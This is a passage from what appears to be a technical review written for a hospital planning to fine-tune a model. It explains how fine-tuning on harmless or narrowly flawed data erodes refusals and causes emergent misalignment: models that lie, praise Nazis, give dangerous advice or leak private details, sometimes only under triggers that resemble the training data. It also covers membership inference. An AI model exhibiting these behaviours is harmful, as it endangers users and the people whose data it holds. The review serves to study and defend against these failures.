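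Other kinds of safety training affect later parts of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened this model's refusals less than the original model's.

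### Harmless examples that push like harmful ones

A second explanation puts the cause in particular training examples. Suppose the model takes one small step on example z. The loss on another example z′ then falls by approximately

η × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where η is the learning rate and the dot product is large when the two gradients point the same way. If z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a harmless example whose gradient points in the same direction makes that harmful answer more probable.

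He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly. After training on the top 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 66.5% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. For Dolly, the rates were 53.3% with the top 100 and 8.2% with a random 100. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems, which someone checking a dataset by eye would be unlikely to remove.

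The ranking worked better when He and colleagues computed the gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer, which fits the idea that refusals depend on how an answer begins.

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked instead for harmless examples with unusually large gradients, without comparing them to harmful ones. After fine-tuning on 100 such examples from Alpaca, Llama-2's average harmfulness was 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after 100 random examples and 3.55 after openly harmful data. Their first attempt at selecting examples mostly picked ones with very short answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples with answers of under four tokens, and it became much more harmful, though its harmful answers were also very short. They, too, attribute this to the first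 few tokens, since a three-token answer puts all the training on the opening.

Some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others. Guo and colleagues tested whether refusals still weaken without those examples by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of 100 Alpaca examples. One set contained the examples ranked lowest by a method based on that of He and colleagues, and the other contained those ranked lowest by the method of Guan and colleagues. Harmful compliance rose from 6.2% before training to 52.7% with the first set and 66.7% with the second, compared with 76.2% with random examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting gradients make the damage worse but are not necessary for it.

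The test is weaker than it looks, though its conclusion may be right. Its first ranking measured only similarity to harmful examples, and He and colleagues had already found that such a ranking fails. After fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, their model gave harmful answers 53.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the 100 highest-ranked. The ranking worked only when they also considered each example's similarity to refusals of the same harmful requests, which cut the rate for the lowest-ranked examples to 3.8%. The test's second ranking favours long answers, so its lowest-ranked examples may include many short ones, which can be damaging for other reasons. A fair test would use He and colleagues' two-sided ranking on Llama-3.1.

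The two lines of work also produced conflicting results for mathematics. He et al. found that fine-tuning on random mathematics problems weakened refusals more than fine-tuning on random everyday instructions. In the larger experiment by Cao et al., fine-tuning on school mathematics left refusals intact in seven of eight models.

### Curvature and the fourth-power law

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that harmless training can at first miss the directions in the space of a model's weights that refusals depend on, and then bend towards them. This is surprising because the size of that space suggests that harmless training should miss those directions almost completely. If refusals depend on ten directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random direction would have, on average, only about one part in 800 million of its squared length in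 those ten.

The argument needs a measure of how sensitive the model's answers are to each direction. For a prompt x and an answer y, let s be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. It is a list with one number per weight, saying how much a small change in that weight would alter the answer's log-probability. The Fisher matrix is the average of s times its own transpose:

F = E[s sᵀ]

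The average runs over a set of prompts and over the answers that the model itself gives to them. If the weights change by a small amount Δ, the KL divergence from the old model to the new one on those prompts is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

When the prompts are harmful requests, this measures how far the model's answers to them have moved. Springer and colleagues treat that movement as the harm, assuming that the model's original answers were right. An eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ measures how sharply the answers change along it. Moving the weights a distance b in that direction causes harm of ½λb², so harm grows with the square of the distance.

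An example with two weights shows how the drift itself can grow with the square of time. Suppose refusals depend on weight b but not on weight a, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − 0.2ab, with both weights starting at zero. The slope of this loss in the b direction is −0.2a, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only a. Once a is above zero, raising b also lowers the loss, so training begins to increase b as well. If t is training time (roughly, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), a is approximately t. Weight b then grows at a rate of about 0.2t, so its drift is about 0.1t². With λ equal to 2, the harm is b², or about 0.01t⁴. Doubling the training time from 1 to 2 therefore multiplies the harm by 16, from 0.01 to 0.16.

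For a full model, the change in the weights after time t is

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½t² Hg + smaller terms

Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term causes no harm, but the second term does if Hg has a component in them. If γ is the size of that component, weighted by the square root of the Fisher matrix, the harm is at least about γ²t⁴/8.

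The law assumes that refusals depend on a small number of directions, that the first gradient barely overlaps with those directions, and that the curvature still turns the path towards them. It also assumes that training follows a smooth path of plain gradient descent, whereas real fine-tuning usually takes noisy steps with the Adam optimiser. If the first gradient does overlap with the sensitive directions, the drift grows in proportion to time and the harm grows only with the square of time, so doubling the time would multiply the harm by 4. The experiments of He and colleagues suggest that some harmless examples overlap from the first step.

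The proof also has a gap. It approximates harm using the Fisher matrix and bounds the resulting error only by a multiple of t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could cancel the t⁴ term that the law describes. The law follows only if this error is negligible, which the paper's assumptions do not guarantee.

Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory experimentally. They confirmed that the Fisher matrix has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. They also fine-tuned two models, of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, harmful datasets overlapped more than harmless ones, except that a damaging subset of Alpaca did not clearly stand out. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly track harmfulness. They did not compute γ, because second derivatives take too much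 compute at this scale, and they did not track how the harm changed over time.

Existing measurements over time look nothing like fourth-power growth. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise in harmful compliance doubled between steps 25 and 50, but grew by only 2 points between steps 50 and 100. These results do not refute the law, because it covers only the earliest part of training and measures KL divergence instead of compliance. But that early part would have to end within a couple of dozen steps, so a hospital cannot use the law to predict the effects of a 900-step run.

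Springer and colleagues also call the degradation inevitable when their conditions hold. They say that all the fine-tuning they tried increased harmfulness, but their table has two exceptions. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 1.11 for harmfulness before training, and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

### Routing to the output

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning preserves the model's internal signals that a request is harmful but disrupts the path from those signals to a refusal. They call this path "routing" and place it in the last layers.

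In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca for five epochs. The table shows the model's harmful compliance rate on the 330 harmful instructions and its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Training | Harmful compliance (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 |
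| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples cut the part of Llama's MMLU score above chance by almost a third, and 5,000 examples left the model barely better than chance. Guo and colleagues describe this loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of refusals, but it is large enough that these results reflect general damage as well as any effect specific to refusals.

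The LoRA results show more clearly that refusals can weaken while a model keeps most of its general ability. After 5,000 examples, compliance had risen by almost 39 points, while MMLU had fallen by only about 3. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on 100 examples shows a similar gap, with compliance rising from 7.3% to 63.6% and MMLU falling from 74.3% to 69.7%.

Part of the evidence for routing comes from the Fisher matrix. Guo and colleagues first gave the model extra training in refusing, which cut the largest Fisher eigenvalues in most layers to about a hundredth of their previous size. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the largest eigenvalue of one matrix in the last layer 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They interpret this as a sign that the path to refusal has become sharp, and therefore fragile, near the output.

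The changes in the eigenvalues may largely be another measure of how often the model refused, which rose and then fell. The researchers used an empirical Fisher matrix, which is computed from fixed target answers (in this case refusals) instead of answers sampled from the model. The push on a target token is 1 minus its probability, and the matrix contains squares of such pushes. At a probability of 0.99 the square is 0.0001, and at 0.90 it is 0.01, a hundred times larger. The matrix therefore shrinks as refusals become more likely and grows as they become less so. This would not explain why the eigenvalues in the middle layers kept falling while those at the end rose, so there may still be something particular about the last layers.

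Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the refusing model into the fine-tuned one, a layer at a time, at the position where the model computes the first token of its answer. They measured the refusal margin, which is the highest logit among a set of refusal words minus the highest among a set of compliance words. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original margin.

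We can learn very little from this number about where the damage is. After the last layer, only a rescaling and one matrix multiplication remain before the logits, so copying that layer's activations comes close to copying the prediction itself. This would restore nearly all of the margin even if the damage had happened much earlier.

The researchers translated the activations at every layer into logits, as if each layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the logits for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliance words rose earlier and ended up higher. This supports the claim that some tendency to refuse survives fine-tuning.

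The damage is also easy to reverse. Training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and fifty were enough for a model fine-tuned on 5,000. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful across 11 categories, so most of that knowledge was probably still there. Jain et al. similarly found that hidden capabilities came back within a few steps of further training. Guo and colleagues tested the repaired models' knowledge and comprehension, but those tests would not show whether the models had started refusing harmless questions.

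They also started the answers with "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. This cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They argue that the model must have kept its knowledge about safety, since the phrase adds none. But in experiments by Qi and colleagues, a base model with no safety training responded to an apology in the same way, which undermines this argument.

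### Reading harmfulness from the activations

Cao and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuning erases the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. For each downloaded model, they used 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests to train two probes per layer, one at the last token of the user's request and one at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins.

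They then froze the probes and applied them to all 138 fine-tuned models. Freezing the probes let them test whether the information was still where it had been, since a probe retrained on each model could find it wherever it had moved. They measured the probes' success by separation, which is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests divided by the spread of the scores.

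At the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Separation there would have fallen if the models had forgotten what harmful requests look like.

The change was at the template's last token. There, fine-tuned models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for those with intact refusals. Harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed in place. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the question about robbing a bank moved from 1.02 to 0.52 in Llama-3.1-8B after training on Alpaca. After training on mathematics, it was at 1.01 and the model still refused.

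Across the 138 models, compliance rose more where the drift had left less separation (rank correlation −0.87). Within a single model, the requests it complied with had also moved further than those it still refused (median position 0.39 against 0.62). OLMo-2-13B, the only model whose refusals weakened after training on school mathematics, had its lowest separation after that training. After 25 steps, the median separation had already fallen to 0.50, although compliance had made less than half of its eventual rise.

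Some of this change is unrelated to harm, because any fine-tuning changes how answers start, and the model computes that start at the template's last token. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for whether a request was long or short. Its separation at that token fell to 0.72 in models that kept their refusals and 0.58 in those that did not. The difference between the two groups was much larger for the harmfulness probe, so the general change accounts for only part of the result. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered a median of 0.67 of the separation at that token. Some of the information had therefore moved to where the frozen probe could not read it, and some of the separation was gone.

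The probe at the request probably measures harmful content, while the probe at the template's last token measures something closer to an inclination to refuse. The researchers tried both on harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models often refuse by mistake. In the downloaded models, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47–83% of these requests as harmful, and the probe at the request flagged only 1–6%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that signs of harmfulness are far clearer at the tokens that open the assistant's turn than at the tokens of the answer, even when those opening tokens are inserted partway through an answer.

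The near-perfect result at the request is partly due to the test, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which makes them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the request and 0.46 at the template's last token. The separation still falls more at the last token, but it is not fully intact at the request. A probe also shows only what can be read from the activations, which may not be what the model uses, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the loss of refusals.

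### Training that replaces a refusal with an answer

Chat models sometimes refuse reasonable questions. A pharmacist's dataset might well include some, such as a question from a hospital ward about how much of an opioid is fatal. If the downloaded model would refuse that question and the recorded answer gives the dose, training on this harmless example teaches the model to answer where it used to refuse, much as openly harmful data would.

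*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model to answer harmless questions it tends to refuse can also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on such questions, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially, and it rose more when these examples made up a larger share of the training data.

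Refusals weakened only when the model's change from refusing the training questions to answering them was large and no surface cue let it answer them without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 91% of the questions in a dataset with no simple cue and 94% in a dataset with one. It failed to refuse 69% of harmful test requests after training on the first dataset and 5% after training on the second.

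That is a big difference from nearly the same starting point, though it comes from one training run per dataset. In this comparison, Wang and colleagues also identified refusals by keyword matching, which can undercount them.

They built these datasets on purpose, and no one has measured how often the same thing happens by accident. It probably explains little of the damage from Alpaca, since a chat model presumably refuses few everyday instructions. It could matter more in medicine, law or security, where legitimate questions often sound dangerous. The hospital could get a rough idea by running its 3,600 questions through the downloaded model and counting the refusals.

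### Which explanations fit together

The first-token explanation, the routing explanation and the probe results are largely compatible, and may well describe the same failure. The model computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token. If the activations there become more like those for a harmless request, words that begin a compliant answer can become more probable than words that begin a refusal. The rest of the answer then follows from that compliant beginning. This can happen while a probe can still detect harmfulness from the activations at the request, and it would explain why a few examples are enough to restore refusals.

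Researchers disagree about where in the network the change begins. Guo and colleagues emphasise the last layer. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened and intact refusals start to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and before the halfway point in five of the eight models. Activations in a middle layer depend only on the weights up to that layer, so a difference that appears there cannot have started in the last layer, although the last layers may add to it. The probe evidence is stronger on this point, because the 96.9% result from copying the last layer could not have located the damage.

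The explanations based on gradients and on replaced refusals concern the data, so they can be true alongside any of these. An example that replaces a refusal with an answer probably has a gradient that makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, so a good ranking should find it among the damaging examples. Curvature could explain how data can do damage even if their gradients miss the sensitive directions at first. Different datasets could do their damage in different ways, but curvature has the least direct evidence, since nobody has measured the bending in a real language model.

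None of these explanations yet accounts for the clearest pattern in the data. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions weakens refusals in most models, but fine-tuning on school mathematics does so in very few. The mathematics solutions used for training also tend to start without pleasantries, so an unexpected first word cannot be the full explanation. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune the models that Cao and colleagues tested using the loss from Qi and colleagues, which limits changes to the first tokens of a response. If this also kept the activations at the template's last token from shifting, and the models still refused harmful requests, the case for a single mechanism would be much stronger.

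## When does training on a narrow task change behaviour elsewhere?

Besides weakening a model's refusals of harmful requests, fine-tuning can make it give harmful answers to people who didn't ask for them. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of flawed answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant never mentioned the hole. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues.

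How often it did so depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team found rates of 20% on eight questions it picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

The experiment's two controls, GPT-4o trained on secure code and GPT-4o trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, did not show this behaviour. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and a common interpretation is that the model learns from an assistant that harms its user without saying so. Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and got misaligned answers when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose, which weakens the evidence from the second control.

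Training on insecure code has a much weaker effect in open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them, with up to 671 billion parameters, on secure or insecure code and had them complete 240 neutral sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B gave significantly worse completions with both random seeds after training on insecure code. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

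### Bad advice

Bad advice affects open-weight models far more. Turner, Soligo and colleagues built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on these datasets made up to 40% of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

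In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on 5,400 examples of either good or subtly harmful advice in each of three fields. They then sampled 30 answers to each of Betley's eight questions. The table shows the share of answers (%) that a model judge classified as both misaligned and coherent, first after training on good advice, then after training on harmful advice.

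| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4, 22.9 | 0, 23.8 | 0, 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0, 20.7 | 0, 21.3 | 0.4, 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0, 27.5 | 0.4, 16.7 | 0, 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0, 35.0 | 0, 25.4 | 0, 27.1 |

The near-zero rates after training on good advice matter most to the hospital, because they mean the problem came from the flawed answers rather than from training on a specialist subject.

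Misalignment rates of a few per cent are harder to interpret. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on odd but harmless preferences, either aesthetic or scatological. A judge rated 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% another team had found after training on insecure code. Rates of 20% to 40% are well above that level.

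The largest comparison so far covers eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on 3,202 test items outside the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

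Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it got worse by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

Both the top and bottom of that ranking are uncertain. Ministral also lost almost 7 points of general ability, which may account for some of its bad answers. Because Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, the LoRA adapters reached attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, so it may have changed less. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

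They found no clear relation to model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (correlation 0.67). The training data may explain the disagreement. Training on insecure code seems to have much effect only on very large models, while training on bad advice also affects small ones.

Betley's eight questions can also miss considerable changes in behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on these questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the scale above. Gemma-4-31B, which looked resistant overall, scored 0.425 for deception.

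### A shared persona

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, some with a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text.

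The strongest of these features, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

One explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to write in the voices of many kinds of characters. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss because it makes every bad answer in the training data more probable. That character also has opinions about power, crime and other people, so the model becomes more likely to express those too.

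Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open-weight models. Gemma 3 27B has one that is active when users try to talk the assistant into an "evil" mode. Adding it to a model trained only on good advice produced 62% misaligned answers, more than any of the fine-tuning runs did. In three of the models, steering with features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect. However, only a fifth of the features chosen by theme caused misalignment, and subtracting some that caused a lot of it did little to remove it. There is good evidence for the persona account as a description of what these features can do, but weaker evidence that it fully explains what fine-tuning does.

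Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that insecure code does not push a model in the same internal direction as bad advice, contrary to the claim that every dataset pushes it in much the same direction. Soligo and colleagues had found that the directions from different bad-advice datasets mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li, Dai and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

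Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on prompts further from the training data. They measured distance by comparing the original model's activations on each test prompt with the average for the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the misalignment on average.

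They conclude that the model has not taken on a general evil persona, because models instructed to act evil showed no such pattern with distance. That comparison is less clear than the average suggests, because the correlation for instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo it was almost the same as after fine-tuning. The results rule out a persona that is equally strong everywhere, but are consistent with one that appears mainly in familiar settings.

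Whether a prompt counts as familiar seems to depend more on its task than on its subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. If the hospital's data were badly flawed, further problems would be more likely to appear in advice on other subjects than in summaries of medical notes.

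Narrow training on images can also change behaviour elsewhere. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then tested it on unrelated prompts. A judge scored the worst of three answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment. With a rank-8 adapter, the average was 39 on questions about images but only 1 on text alone. At rank 128, the scores were 71 and 41. The training data were overtly harmful, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary mistakes in training data, but it shows that a developer who trains on images cannot rely on a text-only test.

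### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

When fine-tuned on bad medical advice, a model that gave bad advice only about medicine would have just as low a training loss as one that gave bad advice on other subjects too. A small example shows why training may not produce the narrower behaviour.

Suppose a bad answer starts with a probability of 0.01 on every prompt. Training can raise its logit by adding two weights, b on all prompts and w only on medical ones. If every training prompt is medical, the gradients on b and w are equal, so the two weights grow equally from zero. When each reaches 3, the bad answer has a probability of 0.80 on medical prompts and 0.17 on all others. Setting b to 0 and w to 6 would give the same training loss, but nothing in the training data favours that solution.

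Evidence from real models, which have billions of weights, points to the same conclusion. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss. In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

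Schreiber and Goldstein are more hopeful about stopping training early. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-code task before the misalignment became detectable. But they counted misalignment as detectable only when the difference from the model trained on secure code was statistically significant, so a small change could have come earlier. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

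### How many flawed examples does it take?

Nearly all these datasets contain only bad answers, most of which a language model was asked to write. A company's records include mistakes but are rarely all bad.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of flawed answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, but with insecure code it appeared only when the code made up 75% of the data. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of answers were flawed, although the misalignment score was still zero.

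Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o in coding, finance, health and law. Their graphs show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and none in coding. They nevertheless conclude that 10% is enough for a dramatic loss of safety, which their results do not support. Gulati and Raval also report a large effect from 10% harmful data, but their score and its margin of error are identical to those for the rank-8 adapter, possibly through a copying error, so their result is not reliable evidence either.

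A fine-tuned model can give few misaligned answers to standard questions but many more when the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data were insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, as in the coding data. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, 22.3% of answers were misaligned.

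The example with two weights suggests why. Good answers to non-medical prompts push b back towards zero, so the bad behaviour has to come from w. The model therefore learns to behave badly only when the prompt resembles the flawed part of its data.

The same team tested this with recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

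This could also explain why bad advice causes misalignment at a smaller share of the training data than bad code does. Most of Betley's questions resemble requests for advice, so they already contain the cue. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, adding ordinary conversations to bad medical, financial or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly.

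The hospital should therefore worry more about related errors than scattered ones. If one pharmacist's answers about one class of drug are consistently dangerous, the model has a cue for when to be wrong, which it wouldn't have if 3% of the hospital's answers were wrong at random. The hospital should check for clusters of related errors and run its safety tests in the same format as its training data.

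It is unclear whether human writing is safer to train on than synthetic data. Vetter and colleagues found that training on web documents that strongly activated the harmful features did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum and found broad misalignment even with the answers that readers had rated highest, though the lowest-rated ones caused more. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment after training on harmless human text, in models that had also become slightly incoherent. Human-written answers may therefore disturb a chat model's behaviour without teaching it malice.

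Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to suppress once someone notices it. After fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues restored it with 35 training steps on secure code, using four examples per step. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the repair may be shallower than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery depended largely on differences in answer length between the datasets. Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

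### Harmless data and users' information

Training on data without flawed answers can also change behaviour elsewhere. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model shares personal information only where appropriate. The model sees this information in a user's emails, files or earlier conversations, not in its training data.

Researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant asked before looking through the user's emails or files. In the other, it used whatever was relevant without asking, which was proper for that role. They trained models on one kind of answer or the other, then tested them on 493 scenarios about what to disclose to whom. Training on the answers that didn't ask first cut accuracy by an average of 70% relative to its starting value, so a model that began at 90% would fall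 to 27%. Training on the answers that did ask cut it by less than 1.5%.

Real datasets had a smaller effect. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy (%) on the same scenarios.

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| The same, with users' demographic details | 33.3 | 22.1 |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | 28.5 | 24.2 |
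| Customer support | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| Code that prints internal variables | 20.2 | 18.8 |

Training on school mathematics caused almost no fall in privacy performance. After training on the empathetic conversations or customer support, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by no more than 2% and their general knowledge changed little, so ordinary safety tests would have missed the fall in privacy performance. Removing the 10% of empathetic conversations that most strongly opposed the model's internal representation of privacy reduced the fall from 24.3% to 14.9% in GPT-4o mini.

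Five of the six models in the study belong to OpenAI, and only Llama-3-8B is open-weight. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about open-weight models in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 answers that encouraged researchers to keep and share their data, which is good advice in science. They then asked the models about other situations, such as handling an app's user records. Between 11.9% and 31.2% of the answers were misaligned, up from 0.2–2.4% before the training.

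The models still did well on Betley's questions, with at most 0.8% misaligned answers. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding good answers about user privacy did. The test questions were designed to resemble the training data closely, which probably exaggerates the effect. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

The hospital's data carry this risk even if every answer is correct. Ward staff include a patient's details in their questions, and the pharmacist rightly uses them freely in the answers. A model trained on those exchanges might reveal such details just as freely when a relative or an outside supplier asks. The hospital can test this with prompts in which people who have no right to the information ask about invented patients.

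## Can the private training data be recovered from the fine-tuned model?

A fine-tuned model can reveal details from its training data even when nobody has tampered with the model the developer started from. If someone has, the fine-tuned model can leak much more.

Fine-tuning on private data creates two separate privacy risks, membership inference and extraction. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce all or part of a record that the person asking does not have. Membership inference can do harm even without extraction. If a hospital trains a model only on questions from its HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the data also learns the patient's diagnosis.

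### Why training leaves a trace

The model can lower its loss partly by learning how pharmacists write, but that doesn't let it predict details such as a name, a date or an unusual dose. It can lower the loss on those details only by memorising them. Training for several epochs on a small dataset repeatedly raises the probability of the same details.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) examined tokens that the fine-tuned model still failed to predict. Fine-tuning had moved the correct token up the model's ranking 50–69% of the time in texts from the training data and 40–52% of the time in other texts. The difference between the two groups of texts was four to six times smaller for tokens that the model predicted correctly.

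### Membership inference

Suppose someone has two records and wants to know which one the hospital trained on. The table gives invented losses per token for each.

| Record | Loss, downloaded model | Loss, fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare drug interaction (seen in training) | 2.90 | 2.10 | −0.80 |
| Routine paracetamol question (unseen) | 1.60 | 1.40 | −0.20 |

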